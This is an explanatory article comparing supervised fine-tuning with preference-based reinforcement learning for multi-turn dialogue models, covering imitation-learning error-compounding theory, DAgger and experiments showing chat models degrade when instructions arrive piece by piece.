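# Training AI for long conversations: supervised learning versus preference-based reinforcement learning

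## How dialogue models are trained, and what long conversations add

A dialogue model is a language model that talks with a person over several turns, as a chatbot or an automated tutor does. Developers first train it to predict ordinary text, then adapt it to conversation in a second stage, post-training, which mainly uses two kinds of method. Supervised fine-tuning trains the model to predict the replies in a fixed set of example conversations. Preference-based reinforcement learning trains it to produce replies that people, or a second model fitted to people's judgements, rate highly. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). According to Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), modern models trained with RLHF always go through supervised fine-tuning first. The practical question is therefore mostly what preference training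 adds. Its supporters expect it to add most in long conversations.

Suppose a student asks an automated tutor for help with the equation 3(x − 2) = 12, and the tutor expands the bracket carelessly and writes 3x − 2 = 12. The student continues from there, gets x = 14/3, sees that the book's answer is 6, and asks what went wrong in the division. The division was correct, and the tutor now has to answer a question caused by its own error earlier in the transcript. Had it written 3x − 6 = 12, the student would have moved on to the next exercise. A collection of transcripts from careful human tutors would contain many conversations that go smoothly, but hardly any in which the tutor has to deal with its own mistake.

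### A conversation as a sequence of decisions

Gao, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Regressing the Relative Future*, write a conversation down as a Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of an agent that acts repeatedly in a changing situation. The state is the whole transcript up to the user's latest message. The action is the model's next reply, and the user supplies the next step by answering it. With x for user messages and y for replies, the state at turn h is

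sₕ = (x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …, xₕ).

The model is a policy π, a rule that gives a probability π(yₕ | sₕ) to every possible reply. The user then sends xₕ₊₁, which the model cannot predict with certainty, and the exchange continues for H turns, the horizon. In this version, the complete transcript receives a single score at the end. *Iterative Policy Optimization* (2025) uses a similar set-up for agents that deal with customers, with a reward of zero until an outcome such as a purchase or a resolved complaint. *Beyond Single-Turn* (Li, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, instead adds up a utility for each turn. This utility can represent correctness, teaching quality, safety or the user's satisfaction.

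Whatever the reward, a model's replies partly determine its later inputs. Two AI tutors that answer the same first question differently will soon be reading different transcripts. This can lead to distribution shift, a difference between the conversation histories in the training data and those the model encounters in use. Li and colleagues distinguish static evaluation, in which the transcript is fixed in advance and the model only fills in the next reply, from interactive evaluation, in which the reply affects what the user sends next. Only interactive evaluation can detect the problems that a tutor's careless reply causes later in the conversation.

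The value of a reply also depends on what follows it. Reinforcement-learning researchers write Q(sₕ, yₕ) for the expected final score if the model gives reply yₕ after the conversation so far, sₕ, and then continues as usual. A clarifying question can look like a poor answer by itself but have a high Q because it prompts the user to state a constraint they forgot to mention.

### Copying recorded replies

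Supervised fine-tuning uses no scores at all. It adjusts the model to minimise the negative log-probability of the recorded replies. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning*, state the objective for a single prompt and response; for a recorded conversation it becomes

loss = −Σₕ log π(yₕ | sₕ), summed over the turns h = 1, …, H.

A recorded reply adds 0.69 to the loss if the model gave it probability 0.5, and 4.6 if the model gave it probability 0.01. The log-probability of a reply is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, the word fragments that a language model produces one at a time. Training code normally masks the user's messages so that the model learns to write only the assistant's side. A chapter summary from the publisher Manning gives two options for the assistant's turns, which are to train on only the final one or on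 all of them.

In every term of the sum, the history sₕ comes from the recorded conversation. When the model learns the tutor's third reply, the transcript contains the human tutor's first two replies, regardless of what the model would have written. If the model would have written a bad second reply, the loss at turn two goes up, but later turns still use the human tutor's reply. The model never sees a student react to its mistake, so it gets no practice at recovering from it. In use, all the earlier tutor replies in the transcript are the model's own.

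Thinking Machines Lab's *On-Policy Distillation* compares this kind of training to learning chess by watching a grandmaster. The moves are excellent, but a novice will rarely reach the positions in which the grandmaster plays them. One early mistake that the expert never makes can lead the learner further and further from the training data. Jiang and colleagues relate supervised fine-tuning to behaviour cloning, which means learning to act by predicting an expert's recorded actions and has the same weakness. Theorists have worked out how fast the resulting errors can grow with the number of steps.

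However, this weakness comes more from the data than from the loss. Transcripts of tutors who make mistakes and then recover would teach the model some recovery. Supervised training can also include the model's own output, though it usually doesn't. A developer can let the model write several replies, keep those that a scoring model rates best, and apply the ordinary supervised loss to them. Lambert lists this procedure, called rejection sampling, as the most basic technique in the RLHF family.

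### Learning from comparisons

People can often tell which of two replies is better more easily than they can write a good one, and preference-based methods make use of this. Two papers gave these methods their familiar form. At OpenAI, Ouyang and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, hired about 40 contractors to write example answers to prompts and to rank four to nine machine-written answers at a time. At Anthropic, Bai and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers chat with a model over many turns. At each turn the worker chose between two replies, and the conversation continued from the chosen one. The team retrained its models roughly weekly and had the workers chat with the new versions.

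The next step turns such choices into a score. A reward model r(s, y) reads a history and a reply and returns one number. Developers usually fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(s, A) − r(s, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

If two responses have equal scores, each has a predicted 50% chance of being preferred. If one scores 1 point higher, its chance is 73%, and if it scores 3 points higher, its chance is 95%. Fitting the reward model means choosing its parameters to minimise −log σ(r(s, preferred) − r(s, rejected)) over the collected pairs.

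This formula depends only on differences between scores. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, point out that adding any quantity that depends only on the prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. This matters for long conversations because, if the judges only compare two replies to the same history, their choices don't constrain how the scores of one history relate to those of another. The data can show that admitting the bracket error is a better reply than checking the division, but they contain no direct evidence that the conversation with the bracket error has gone worse than the one without it.

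With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the policy to score well without straying too far from a reference policy π₀, usually the model as supervised fine-tuning left it:

maximise E[r(s, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀).

The second term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(π ‖ π₀) is the average of log(π/π₀) over the policy's own replies. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as π favours replies that π₀ would seldom give. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. The reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and without the penalty the policy may collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. The coefficient β sets how heavily divergence from π₀ counts against reward.

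This problem has an exact solution. The best policy is

π(y | s) = π₀(y | s) · exp(r(s, y)/β) / Z(s),

where Z(s) rescales the probabilities so that they add up to one. To see why, call the right-hand side π⁺. The objective then rearranges into β log Z(s) − β · KL(π ‖ π⁺), whose first part does not depend on π and whose second part is largest, at zero, when π equals π⁺. So the optimum takes the reference policy and reweights each reply by exp(reward/β).

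Suppose the reference tutor has two possible replies to the confused student. It checks the division 90% of the time and admits the bracket error 10% of the time, and the admission scores one point higher. The optimal policy admits the error 23% of the time when β = 1, 45% when β = 0.5, and over 99.9% when β = 0.1. A reply with zero probability under the reference policy stays at zero for any β, so preference training under this objective redistributes probability among replies the model could already write.

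Rafailov and colleagues solved the same formula for the reward, which gives r = β log(π/π₀) + β log Z(s). The Z terms cancel when two replies to the same history are compared. Their method, direct preference optimization (DPO), can therefore fit the policy directly to a stored set of comparisons, with no separate reward model and no sampling during training. DPO aims at the same optimum as RLHF, but a developer who downloads a public set of comparisons and runs DPO on it is training on text that other models wrote, much as in supervised fine-tuning.

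The penalty is no longer universal. The Allen Institute for AI dropped it from the reinforcement-learning stage of its open model. The technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), calls this common practice and reports no over-optimisation or instability as a result. That stage combines scores from a language-model judge with automatic checks of mathematics, code and instruction-following, and an automatic check of a mathematical answer is harder to exploit than a reward model.

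### Why developers treat a long conversation as one turn

Under the setup above, s could be a twenty-turn transcript and r a judgment of the whole transcript, but in practice RLHF has mostly scored single completions. Lambert's textbook explains that the usual RLHF problem, unlike standard reinforcement learning, has no state transitions. One prompt and one completion make a complete episode, and the completion doesn't affect the next prompt. Ouyang and colleagues called their version a "bandit environment", after the slot-machine problems in which each pull is independent of the others.

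Multi-turn data need only a small adjustment to fit this setup. Gao and colleagues describe treating the first H − 1 exchanges, plus the user's last message, as one long prompt and optimising only the last reply. Rafailov and colleagues handled the Anthropic conversations in this way. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on another open model, describes a more thorough variant, which splits a conversation with n assistant messages into n separate preference samples, each with the full history up to that point. All of those histories came from the supervised training set. The model therefore learns to answer mid-conversation, but it is never trained on how its own answers affect later turns.

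The shortcut is reasonable because it runs on existing single-turn software, needs no human or simulated user in the training loop, and gives the judge a clearer comparison. Olmo 3's multi-turn preference pairs differ only in the last turn because, if the differences were spread over several turns, one version might be better early on and worse later. Of the 259,922 prompts in that preference set, 10,000 (just under 4%) come from the dedicated multi-turn sources.

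Preference training that optimises only the last reply in a conversation has two drawbacks. First, the earlier turns come from a dataset, so the distribution shift of supervised fine-tuning remains, even though the model writes the last reply and a reward model scores it. Second, training stops at that reply, so its effect on later turns isn't rewarded or penalised unless the judge foresaw it. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Shani et al., 2024) calls this turn-by-turn maximisation myopic and proposes using preferences between complete conversations instead. The standard argument against imitation, that the model never encounters the consequences of its own replies, therefore also applies to much of what is called RLHF.

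Much post-training data contains no long conversation histories. *TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) tested how much that matters. Models answered the same question alone and at the end of a conversation of up to eight user turns, and GPT-4.1 chose the better of each model's two answers. If a model did equally well in both settings, its in-conversation answer would win 50% of the time. It won 38.9% of the time for the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Instruct, 40.2% for GPT-5 Chat and 53.2% for Qwen 3 8B.

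Graf and colleagues continued the supervised training of the small supervised-only Olmo model with 10,000 synthetic multi-turn conversations, which raised its score from 30.1% to 42.9%. Adding the same number of conversations to the preference-tuning data raised the preference-tuned version from 35.0% to 41.2%. The extra supervised training also lowered accuracy on a general-knowledge test from 66.7% to 61.4%, while preference tuning left it about the same. Still, most of the improvement came from showing the model longer transcripts, without any change of method. In the multi-turn test, another model wrote the earlier assistant turns, and each user message made sense without them, so the experiment measures how well a model handles a long history but not how well it handles its own mistakes.

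### Three differences inside one comparison

The choice between supervised learning and preference-based reinforcement learning thus combines at least three choices. The first is whether the model trains on recorded conversations or on conversations produced by its current version, known as on-policy data. The second is the training signal, which may be a text to copy, a preference or a score. The third is the unit of judgement, which may be a single turn or the whole conversation. Thinking Machines Lab sorts training methods by the source of the text and how dense the signal is, but sorting methods for dialogue also requires the unit of judgement.

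| Method | Whose conversations | Signal | Unit of judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | Recorded histories and replies | Recorded text, token by token | Single reply |
| Rejection sampling, single-turn form | Recorded histories, the model's own replies | The best-scoring replies, copied token by token | Single reply |
| DPO on stored comparisons | Recorded histories, stored pairs of replies | Preference between two replies | Single reply |
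| RLHF, single-turn form | Recorded histories, the model's own last reply | Reward-model score | Single reply |
| On-policy distillation | The model's own text | A stronger model's probability for each token | Single token |
| Whole-conversation training (Shani and colleagues; Gao and colleagues) | The model's own conversations with a user or user simulator | Preference or score for complete transcripts | Whole conversation |

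Jiang and colleagues show that the supervised update equals a reinforcement-learning update in which the recorded reply receives a reward of 1/π(y | s) and every other reply receives zero, so the reward is larger the less likely the model was to write the recorded reply. In practice, the two methods differ in how much information each training example provides. A recorded reply provides a target for every token, while a verdict on a twenty-turn tutoring session provides one number, and the learning algorithm has to work out from many such numbers that the trouble began with a bracket in the first reply. Judging whole conversations captures delayed consequences but makes it harder to identify which reply caused them.

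Replacing supervised fine-tuning with whole-conversation training changes every column of the table at once, so a developer cannot tell from an improvement alone which change caused it. Thinking Machines Lab cites a cleaner comparison, which holds some things fixed, from the team behind the Qwen3 models. The team started with a model that had been trained to copy a stronger one and scored 55.0% on a set of competition mathematics problems. Reinforcement learning raised the score to 67.6% in 17,920 GPU-hours. On-policy distillation from the same starting model, in which the stronger model grades each token the learner writes, raised it to 74.4% in 1,800 GPU-hours. Both methods trained on the learner's own text, so the advantage came from the signal, which was denser and also carried the stronger model's knowledge. The problems involved no user replies, so the choice between judging turns and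 judging whole conversations did not arise.

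## What theory proves about imitation over many turns

A tutor model trained to imitate careful transcripts can make a mistake and then face a conversation unlike any it trained on. The seriousness of this problem depends on how fast the damage grows with the horizon H, the number of turns. The first theorem about this came from work on computer players for video games, and under it, the damage can grow with the square of H. More recent theorems make different assumptions, and under some of them the length of the conversation hardly matters.

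### One error and the turns after it

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, proved the quadratic bound on what distribution shift can cost.

The argument takes only a few steps. Suppose the expert is deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same reply to the same history. Let εₕ be the probability that the model's reply at turn h differs from the expert's when the expert wrote all the earlier replies. Until its first error, the model is in a conversation that the expert could have had, so the probability that the first error comes at turn h is at most εₕ. From then on the history contains a reply that the expert would never have written, and the rates εₕ no longer limit what the model does. In the worst case turn h and every later turn go badly, which makes H − h + 1 bad turns. This gives

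expected extra bad turns ≤ Σₕ (H − h + 1) · εₕ, summed over the turns h = 1, …, H.

If the average of the error rates is ε, the sum is at most H²ε. It reaches that value when all the errors occur on the first turn. When the error rate is the same at every turn, the sum is εH(H + 1)/2, about half as much but still quadratic in H.

Suppose a tutor has a 1% chance of error at each turn. If the first error spoils every later turn, turn h is good with probability 0.99ʰ, so the expected number of bad turns is about 2 in a 20-turn conversation and 37 in a 100-turn conversation. If the tutor recovers immediately after each error, the expected numbers are 0.2 and 1.

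| Effect of an error | Expected bad turns out of 20 | Expected bad turns out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Spoils one turn | 0.2 | 1 |
| Spoils three turns | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| Spoils all later turns | 2.0 | 37 |
| Upper bound H²ε | 4 | 100 |

If a tutor never recovers from an error, a conversation five times as long has about 19 times as many bad turns. Quadratic growth would give 25 times as many, but the increase is smaller because the number of bad turns cannot exceed the number of turns. The tutors in the table all have the same error rate on the expert's histories, so a developer who measures only the loss on recorded transcripts cannot tell them apart.

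Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, give examples in which the loss does grow quadratically. In one, which they credit to Kääriäinen, a model predicts each item of a sequence from its own previous output. With a 1% error rate, their formula gives 1.9 mistakes in 20 steps and 29 in 100, as one would get if a mistake made every later output wrong until a second mistake cancelled it.

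Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, applied the analysis to language models, treating the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. They bounded the total loss over T tokens between Tε, if errors don't accumulate, and T²ε. For 100 tokens, the upper bound is 100 times the lower. Perplexity, the usual measure of a language model's fit, depends only on ε, so it doesn't show where in this range the loss falls. They measured near-quadratic growth in text from GPT-2, a small early model, but the theory alone permits anything within the bounds.

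### Letting the expert label the model's own histories

Ross, Gordon and Bagnell's remedy is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. To build a tutor this way, the developer would first train a model on the expert's transcripts. The model then holds conversations with students, and afterwards the expert writes, for every turn, the reply they would have given to that history. The students never see these replies. The developer adds the histories and the expert's replies to the training set, trains a new model on everything collected so far, and repeats the cycle. In the early rounds the expert can take some of the live turns, so that a weak model's mistakes don't lead the conversations into situations that a better model would never reach.

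To see what this achieves, imagine that the model handles the first h turns of a conversation and the expert handles the rest. Raising h by one hands a single turn from the expert to the model. If both would have given the same reply, nothing changes. If not, the conversation gets worse by at most u, the largest number of extra bad turns that one wrong reply can cause when the expert takes over immediately afterwards. Going from h = 0 to h = H in this way gives

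expected extra bad turns ≤ u · H · ε,

where ε is now the average error rate on histories that the model itself produces. With enough data in each round, Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger comes within a constant of this bound after a number of rounds roughly proportional to uH.

The quantity u measures how hard it is to recover from a mistake. A tutor who has expanded a bracket wrongly can admit it in the next message, so u is perhaps 1 or 2. With u = 2 and a 1% error rate, the bound allows 0.4 bad turns out of 20 and 2 out of 100. If a customer-service agent has sent a refund to a stranger's account, an expert who takes over may be unable to get it back, and u can be as large as the number of turns left. The bound is then quadratic again, and DAgger has no guaranteed advantage. The two error rates are also not quite comparable, because DAgger has to imitate the expert on a wider range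 of histories, including awkward ones, which may make its ε higher.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In Super Tux Kart, a racing game, the computer learned to steer around a track floating in space from a human player's example. Behaviour cloning did not improve as the human drove more laps, because the laps were much alike and contained few recoveries. With DAgger, which added one lap of data per round, the computer never fell off the track after 15 rounds. In Super Mario Bros., the expert was a planning program that always jumped some distance before an obstacle. Its data had no examples of Mario standing right next to one, so the player trained by behaviour cloning often got stuck there. The DAgger player also got stuck in the early rounds, but the expert then labelled those positions and the player learned to get out of them.

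DAgger is supervised learning and uses no rewards or preferences. It differs from ordinary imitation only in that the conversation histories it trains on come from the model instead of the expert. The argument from compounding errors therefore supports on-policy data, regardless of whether the training signal is supervised or preference-based.

The method is labor-intensive for dialogue because an expert has to write new replies after every round. On-policy distillation avoids this work by having a stronger model grade the learner's text.

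### When the length of the conversation stops mattering

According to *Learning When to Stop* (2026), a paper on imitation in environments that change after training, Rajaraman and colleagues proved in 2020 that the quadratic penalty of behaviour cloning is unavoidable in the worst case, even for a learner that can question the expert as it goes. Their result concerns tabular problems, in which a learner applies nothing it learns about one state to another. *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally* (2021) found a partial exception. If the expert is deterministic and the learner knows exactly how the environment responds to every action, the factor H² falls to H^1.5, and no method can do better. For H = 100, that is 1,000 instead of 10,000. Conversations don't meet the second condition, because no developer knows exactly how users will respond.

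Language models are also far from tabular, because they use the same parameters at every turn, so training on third replies affects thirtieth replies. They train with the logarithmic loss, which is the negative log-probability of the recorded text. Foster, Block and Misra proved in 2024 that with shared parameters and this loss, the horizon penalty largely disappears, provided the model class can represent the expert's policy. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) restates the result and builds on it.

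The proof relies on the fact that log-probabilities add up. The sum over all the tutor's replies is the log-probability of the whole conversation, apart from the student's messages, which contribute the same amount whatever the policy. Minimising the turn-by-turn loss therefore selects the policy under which the complete recorded conversations are most likely, and the standard theory of maximum likelihood applies. It limits the Hellinger distance D, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, between the model's conversations and the expert's. D² is 0 when the distributions are identical and 2 when they have nothing in common. With n recorded conversations and |Π| candidate policies, the following holds with probability at least 1 − δ:

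D² ≤ 2 · ln(|Π|/δ) / n.

If people score whole conversations between 0 and 1, the model's average score is at most D below the expert's. The horizon does not appear in either statement.

Suppose there are a million candidate policies, 10,000 recorded conversations and δ = 1%. Then D² is at most 0.0037 and D at most 0.061, so the model loses at most 0.061 points whether the conversations have 5 turns or 500. A neural network can represent far more than a million policies and needs correspondingly more data, but the bound still does not depend on H as long as the model uses the same parameters at every turn. If it had separate parameters for each turn, ln |Π| would grow in proportion to H.

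Ross and Bagnell's bound still holds here. Ross and Bagnell fix the error rate per turn, while Foster, Block and Misra fix the number of recorded conversations. Longer conversations contain more replies to learn from, so the error rate per turn falls as H rises. If the expert is deterministic, the probability that the model departs from it anywhere in the conversation is at most D², which is 0.37% in the example. That is about 0.018% per turn over 20 turns and 0.0037% per turn over 100. Even if every departure spoiled the entire conversation, the expected number of bad turns would be at most 0.07 out of 20 or 0.37 out of 100, which is the same share.

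A stochastic expert, who may answer the same history in different ways, is harder to copy, and the original analysis barely applies. If a tutor gives a hint half the time and a worked example the other half, a perfect copy disagrees with the tutor's actual choice half the time. With ε = 0.5, the bound H²ε exceeds the length of any conversation longer than two turns. The log-loss theorem still works because it compares distributions of conversations, but its guarantee is weaker. The possible loss is D (0.061) instead of D² (0.0037), and halving it takes four times as much data instead of twice as much. Learning how often a tutor gives hints means estimating a frequency, whereas one clear example is enough to learn what a deterministic tutor does with a given question.

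*Learning When to Stop* also notes that behaviour cloning with the log loss matches the best worst-case rate of any algorithm, including interactive ones. Under these assumptions, DAgger therefore has no general advantage over copying transcripts. On-policy training can help only if the problem has some further feature, such as noise in the expert's feedback or a model that cannot represent the expert. *Behavior Cloning is Not All You Need* (2026) proves better guarantees for on-policy distillation when the expert's feedback is noisy.

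### When the model cannot represent the expert

Statisticians call this second case misspecification. It can arise when a small model copies a large one, or when the expert acts on information that the model does not receive. The models that Ross, Gordon and Bagnell trained to play video games were probably misspecified, because they were simple linear functions of the screen image and the Mario expert could read the game's internal state. They were also trained with losses other than the log loss. That could explain why additional laps did not improve the kart driver, although we would expect them to under the log-loss theorem.

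Rohatgi and colleagues proved that when no model in the class matches the expert exactly, log-loss training can choose one whose squared distance from the expert is larger than the best model's by a factor proportional to the horizon H, even with more data.

A small example shows how this can happen. Suppose the expert is deterministic and training has to choose between two tutors. Tutor A copies the expert perfectly with 99% of students, but the other 1% write in a style it cannot follow, and with them it gives each of the expert's replies a probability of only 5%. Tutor B gives the expert's reply a probability of 98% at every turn with every student. The average loss per turn is 0.01 × 3.0 = 0.030 for tutor A and 0.020 for tutor B, so training selects tutor B, however long the conversations are. But tutor A matches the expert throughout 99% of its conversations, while tutor B does so in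 82% of ten-turn conversations, 67% of twenty-turn conversations and 13% of hundred-turn conversations.

Training makes the wrong choice because the log loss penalizes very improbable replies so heavily that a few conversations dominate the average. Rohatgi and colleagues showed that a different criterion, the ρ-estimator, avoids this problem by comparing the probabilities that candidates give to whole conversations and capping the influence of any single conversation. In the example, it would choose tutor A for conversations of ten turns or more. It uses only the recorded conversations, so they contain enough information to avoid the growth with H. However, the computation is impractical for large models.

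They also found limits on methods that need less computation. Any method that minimises a sum of separate losses for each step can suffer a factor proportional to H. This includes Forward training, a forerunner of DAgger that trains on the learner's own histories, so on-policy data doesn't fully solve the problem either. In the example used for the proof, though, the best model's squared distance from the expert is only 2 to the power −H, about one in a million for 20 steps, and twenty times that is still negligible. For a simplified class of language models, they also proved that no efficient algorithm can stop the factor from growing with H, under a standard cryptographic assumption. In language models each step is a token, so a twenty-turn conversation can have an H in the thousands.

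These results all measure how closely a model can match the expert. When even the best model in the class is far from the expert, coming close to that model helps little, and which mistakes the model makes matters more. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) addresses this case, in which a learner that cannot avoid all mistakes must interact with its environment to find out which ones lead to more. For example, transcripts of a careful tutor cannot show that students ignore a clumsy sentence but get confused after a wrongly expanded bracket, because the tutor does neither. According to *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (2026), when the model class does not contain the expert, imitation from recordings unavoidably depends on how well the recordings cover the relevant situations. Online distillation can avoid that dependence, but only if the probabilities the expert gives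 to different replies align with the reward.

### The bound for dialogue

Wang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *From Static Context to Calibrated Interactive RL*, proved a version of the quadratic bound for conversations. They compare two policies, π and π′. At each turn they take the histories that π′ produces and add up, over all possible replies, the absolute differences between the probabilities that the two policies give. Call the average of this sum εₕ. It is 0 if the policies agree and 2 if they never give the same reply. If the reward at each turn lies between −R and R, and J is the expected total reward, their Theorem 3.1 is, with turns numbered from 1,

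|J(π) − J(π′)| ≤ R · Σₕ (H − h + 1) · εₕ.

The weights match those in the argument for a deterministic expert, but this version also covers stochastic experts. The proof bounds how far the two policies' histories can drift apart. Each turn adds at most εₕ to the gap. The user's answer adds nothing, because users respond the same way to the same transcript, whichever policy wrote it. The gap before a given turn is therefore at most the sum of the earlier deviations, and adding up the possible reward differences over the conversation gives the formula. A companion theorem covers errors in a simulated user.

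Wang and colleagues' theorem gives only an upper bound, so it doesn't establish their conclusion that errors "compound quadratically" when a model trains on fixed histories. The true difference can be far smaller than the bound. For the tutor with a 1% error rate, with R = 1 and a reference tutor that earns 1 point per turn, moving 1% of the probability from good replies to bad ones gives εₕ = 0.02, and the bound for 20 turns is 4.2 points. With that same εₕ, the tutor loses 3.9 points if its first error turns every later reward from 1 to −1, but only 0.4 points if it recovers at once.

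The theorem also holds for any two policies, however they were trained, so it cannot by itself show that one training method is better than another. A model that rephrased every reply without changing its content would have εₕ close to 2 and perform just as well, while one that reinforcement learning had moved far from the human transcripts could have a large εₕ because it was better. The theorem does guarantee that a model cannot do much worse than the reference policy if it stays very close to that policy on the policy's own histories. Supervised fine-tuning aims for this closeness.

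### Which assumptions fit human conversation

Language models meet two of the conditions of Foster, Block and Misra's theorem, because they share parameters across turns and train with the log loss. Human experts, however, are not deterministic. Each person varies from day to day, and most collections of transcripts mix many writers. The stochastic version of the theorem can treat the whole pool as one expert, but its rate is slower. A model that copies the pool faithfully also makes the pool's mistakes, as often as its members do, because the theorem only bounds how far the model falls short of the people it copies. The theorem also assumes that future users will respond like the recorded ones, and people may write differently to a chatbot than they did to a human tutor.

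Conversation is often more forgiving than a kart track without barriers. A student who gets a confusing answer can object, and a good tutor can fix most mistakes in a message or two. This makes u small, but u describes how well an expert could recover from the error. The model benefits only if it has learned to recover too, from its own histories or from recorded conversations that include repairs. Internet text contains many examples of people admitting mistakes, so it would be surprising if a modern model never recovered from an error, as the worst case assumes. Experiments are needed to measure how often finished models fail to recover.

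The weakest assumption seems to be that the expert has only the information available to the model. *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026), a thesis on learning from recorded decisions, treats imitation from confounded demonstrations as a separate problem. Demonstrations are confounded when an unrecorded factor influences both what the expert does and what happens next.

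Suppose a human tutor has marked the students' homework before the chat begins. Five misconceptions are equally common, and every student opens with the same message, "I'm stuck". The tutor names the right misconception each time. A model that sees only the chat minimizes log loss by naming each of the five with probability 20%, so it is wrong with 80% of students, however much data it has. Because the tutor's diagnosis was always correct in the transcripts, the model also learns to carry on as if its guess were correct. The training data contains no conversations in which a student protests a wrong diagnosis.

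DAgger would fix part of this problem. The expert would label the histories that followed a wrong guess, and the model would learn to try another diagnosis, making two wrong guesses on average before the right one. It would still not learn to ask for the student's working, which takes one turn, because a tutor who has seen the homework never needs to ask. Training on a score for the whole conversation could teach the model to ask, since conversations that began with that question would reach the right diagnosis sooner. The model could also learn this by imitation if the developer recorded tutors who had not seen the homework, because they would ask for the working themselves.

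## Experiments on why finished models fail in long conversations

In theory, a single error can ruin a conversation or stop mattering one turn later. Experiments show that finished chat models perform worse when a task takes several turns, but researchers disagree about the cause. A model's earlier replies may lead it to make more errors, as the theory of compounding errors suggests. It may also be answering before it has the facts, losing track of what the user said, or facing harder questions in later turns.

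### The same instruction, whole or in pieces

Laban, Hayashi and colleagues ran the best-known experiment, reported in *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026). They split instructions from existing benchmarks into short messages, which they call shards. One instruction is a school word problem in which Jay can build 20 snowballs an hour, but 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to get to 60. In the conversational version, the user first asks how long it will be before Jay is ready for the snowball fight. Later messages add that the fight is with his sister, then give his hourly rate, his goal and the melting rate.

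Eight snowballs melt each hour, so Jay gains 12 an hour and needs 5 hours. Only the last message mentions the melting, so a model that answers earlier will probably give 3 hours and then have to abandon that answer.

GPT-4o-mini played the user. It had the whole instruction and at each turn revealed the piece that best fit the conversation, so a model that asked a question could get the relevant piece in reply. The model under test had no warning that the details would come gradually. It could attempt an answer at every turn and its best attempt counted, which gave the conversational version an advantage. The team also read several hundred conversations and found that simulator errors had disadvantaged the model in fewer than 2% of cases.

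The experiment ran over 200,000 simulated conversations, covering 15 models and six tasks, with about 100 instructions per task and ten runs of each instruction in each format. In the conversations, the models lost 39% of their single-message score on average. A control format called CONCAT put all the pieces of an instruction into one message as a bulleted list. Scores there stayed at 95% of the original level, so cutting up the instructions lost little information.

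The scores of GPT-4.1, one of the strongest models in the experiment, are typical. All are on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Task | Full instruction | Bullet list (CONCAT) | Piece by piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 96.6 | 88.7 | 72.6 |
| Database queries | 93.0 | 86.5 | 46.0 |
| Function calls | 94.7 | 98.5 | 62.9 |
| Table captions | 54.6 | 54.4 | 28.6 |
| Word problems | 91.7 | 89.7 | 70.7 |
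| Summaries with citations | 26.5 | 26.8 | 13.3 |

A function call is a request in a fixed format that makes another program do something, such as play 20 minutes of Taylor Swift.

Strong and weak models lost similar shares of their scores. The two reasoning models, which write out long reasoning before they reply, also lost similar shares, with o3 losing 36% and DeepSeek-R1 losing 39%.

Most of the loss of reliability came with the second message. In a smaller test, Laban and colleagues divided 31 instructions into between two and eight pieces. For GPT-4o, the gap between good and bad runs of the same instruction was 19 points with one message, 49 with two and 71 with eight. If errors accumulated slowly at a constant rate, we would expect a more gradual rise. However, all 31 instructions were complicated, so even half of one left the model a lot to guess.

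### Good runs and bad runs

The team ran every instruction ten times so they could check whether the models had become less able or less consistent. They defined aptitude as the 90th percentile of the ten scores, roughly what a model achieves on a good run, and unreliability as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Moving from one message to a conversation lowered aptitude by 16% on average and raised unreliability by 112%. In conversation, good and bad runs of the same instruction differed by about 50 points.

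The split between aptitude and unreliability is crude because four of the six tasks are pass-or-fail. Two passes out of ten are enough to put the 90th percentile at 100, and two failures are enough to put the 10th percentile at 0. A model that drops from ten passes to seven therefore keeps all of its aptitude, while its unreliability rises from 0 to 100. Still, the figures show that the models could usually solve the problem in conversation on some of their runs, so they hadn't lost the skill.

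Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words, made single-message answers more consistent. In conversation, about 30 points of unreliability remained even at temperature zero. Laban and colleagues attribute this to small early variations that grow as the conversation continues.

Two other formats tested whether reminders help. In RECAP, the user ends a failed conversation by telling the model that its answers were wrong and listing all the requirements again. In SNOWBALL, the user repeats all the earlier pieces at every turn. The figures below are averages over the four pass-or-fail tasks.

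| Format | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full instruction | 93.0 | 86.8 |
| Bullet list (CONCAT) | 90.9 | 84.4 |
| Piece by piece | 59.1 | 50.4 |
| Piece by piece, then RECAP | 76.6 | 66.5 |
| SNOWBALL | 65.3 | 61.8 |

RECAP recovered about half of GPT-4o's loss. Its final message contains the same requirements as the CONCAT list, but GPT-4o scored 14 points lower when that list followed a conversation than when it was given alone. Something in the earlier conversation therefore lowered the score even when the model had all the requirements.

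Laban and colleagues found that models had problems with both parts of the transcript, the user's fragments and their own replies. They built on their earlier attempts instead of starting afresh, so even correct programs were 27% longer than in the single-message version. The models also neglected the middle of the conversation. In summaries written at the eighth turn, 20% of the citations were to documents from that turn and only 8% each to documents from the second and third. A model could neglect the middle even if it had made no earlier mistakes.

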